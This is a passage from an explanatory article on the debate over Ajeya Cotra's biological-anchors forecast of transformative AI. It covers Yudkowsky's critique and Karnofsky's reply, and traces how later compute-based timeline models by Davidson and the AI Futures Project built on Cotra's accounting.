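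Cotra has kept moving towards earlier dates. In January 2026 she published predictions for the year, and weeks later she called the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". She now works at METR, though she did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence. In November she called the resulting report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the acceleration compounds, so it doesn't replace her 35% estimate.

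### Whether the method was bound to give a low figure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that biological comparisons cannot be used to predict when AI will arrive. He wrote that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He expected whoever built general AI first to use a method to which Cotra's parameter counts and training examples were "wildly inapplicable".

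Yudkowsky's main precedent was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the computing power of a brain to forecast when machines would reach human level. Moravec left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought the forecast had a deeper flaw, which was that nobody knew a given amount of computation would produce a given result. He thought Cotra didn't know this either. He also noted that her median was 30 years away, the proverbial distance for AI forecasts.

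Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Cotra argued that once developers could afford to build TAI by scaling up the methods of 2020, somebody would plausibly have built it that way or by a cheaper route, but she didn't assume they would use those methods. The date when they could afford it is therefore a soft upper limit on the date of TAI. Karnofsky also thought Moravec had done rather well. The common view in 1988 was that such machines were nowhere near, so a forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive by comparison if TAI came around 2060, and even more so if it came sooner, as Yudkowsky expected.

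The upper limit holds only if the compute-intensive route works at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far above GPT-3, perhaps at the level expected of a GPT-4. That now looks wrong, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that scaling has mostly continued to work and that no new paradigm has replaced it. It adds that Yudkowsky was still right about the date, because he expected TAI before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or somebody invented something better.

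If the method sets an upper limit on the date, it sets a lower limit on the probability of TAI by any given year. Karnofsky used it that way for 2036, so on his reading Cotra's 15% was not a best guess. He put the chance at 10% or more, could sympathise with an estimate of 40–50%, and had little sympathy for anything outside that range. Both of Cotra's figures fall within that range, but she recommended reading the model's output as a rough central estimate, even though some of her advisers told her it was closer to the low end.

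Cotra's judgement calls lowered the probability more than the model's structure did, especially her decision to assume slower algorithmic progress than her sources had measured. The structure allowed a higher number, since the aggressive version of the same model gave 45%. Karnofsky made a similar choice in his own forecasts. He felt the burden of proof was on people who expected TAI, so he gave 50% for 2060 where his level of confidence would normally have meant 60–65%.

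The argument resumed in late 2025 and early 2026, when Yudkowsky wrote that the report reflected worse on Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored and cited it, than on Cotra. He said his critique had been clearly correct and had made roughly no difference at Open Philanthropy. Others thought this too harsh. One commenter recalled that in 2020 many people around Open Philanthropy had expected TAI even later, that the report mentioned advisers with shorter timelines, and that Cotra moved a long way in the right direction within two years.

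Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defended the model from his own experience with it. He had replaced the values he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that a method that can give 2030 as easily as 2050 only makes an intuition look rigorous. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A reader of *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* raised the same suspicion about Cotra, and wondered whether she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date if she had got algorithmic progress right.

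Cotra published an aggressive version of her 2020 forecast and told readers which inputs she had studied least, chiefly algorithmic progress. Critics could therefore find the error and correct it without discarding the rest of the model.

Forecasters have since kept Cotra's accounting of computation and algorithms but mostly dropped the biology. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, and put full automation of the economy around 2040, with a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. A 2025 update was instead based on a guess that existing systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and an estimate of how much more computation the remaining tasks would take. It gave a date of about 2030 and a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is between Cotra's short and medium horizon medians. The AI Futures Project's current model estimates the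 requirement from how much AI speeds up programmers, how much AI companies earn and the length of the tasks AI can complete.
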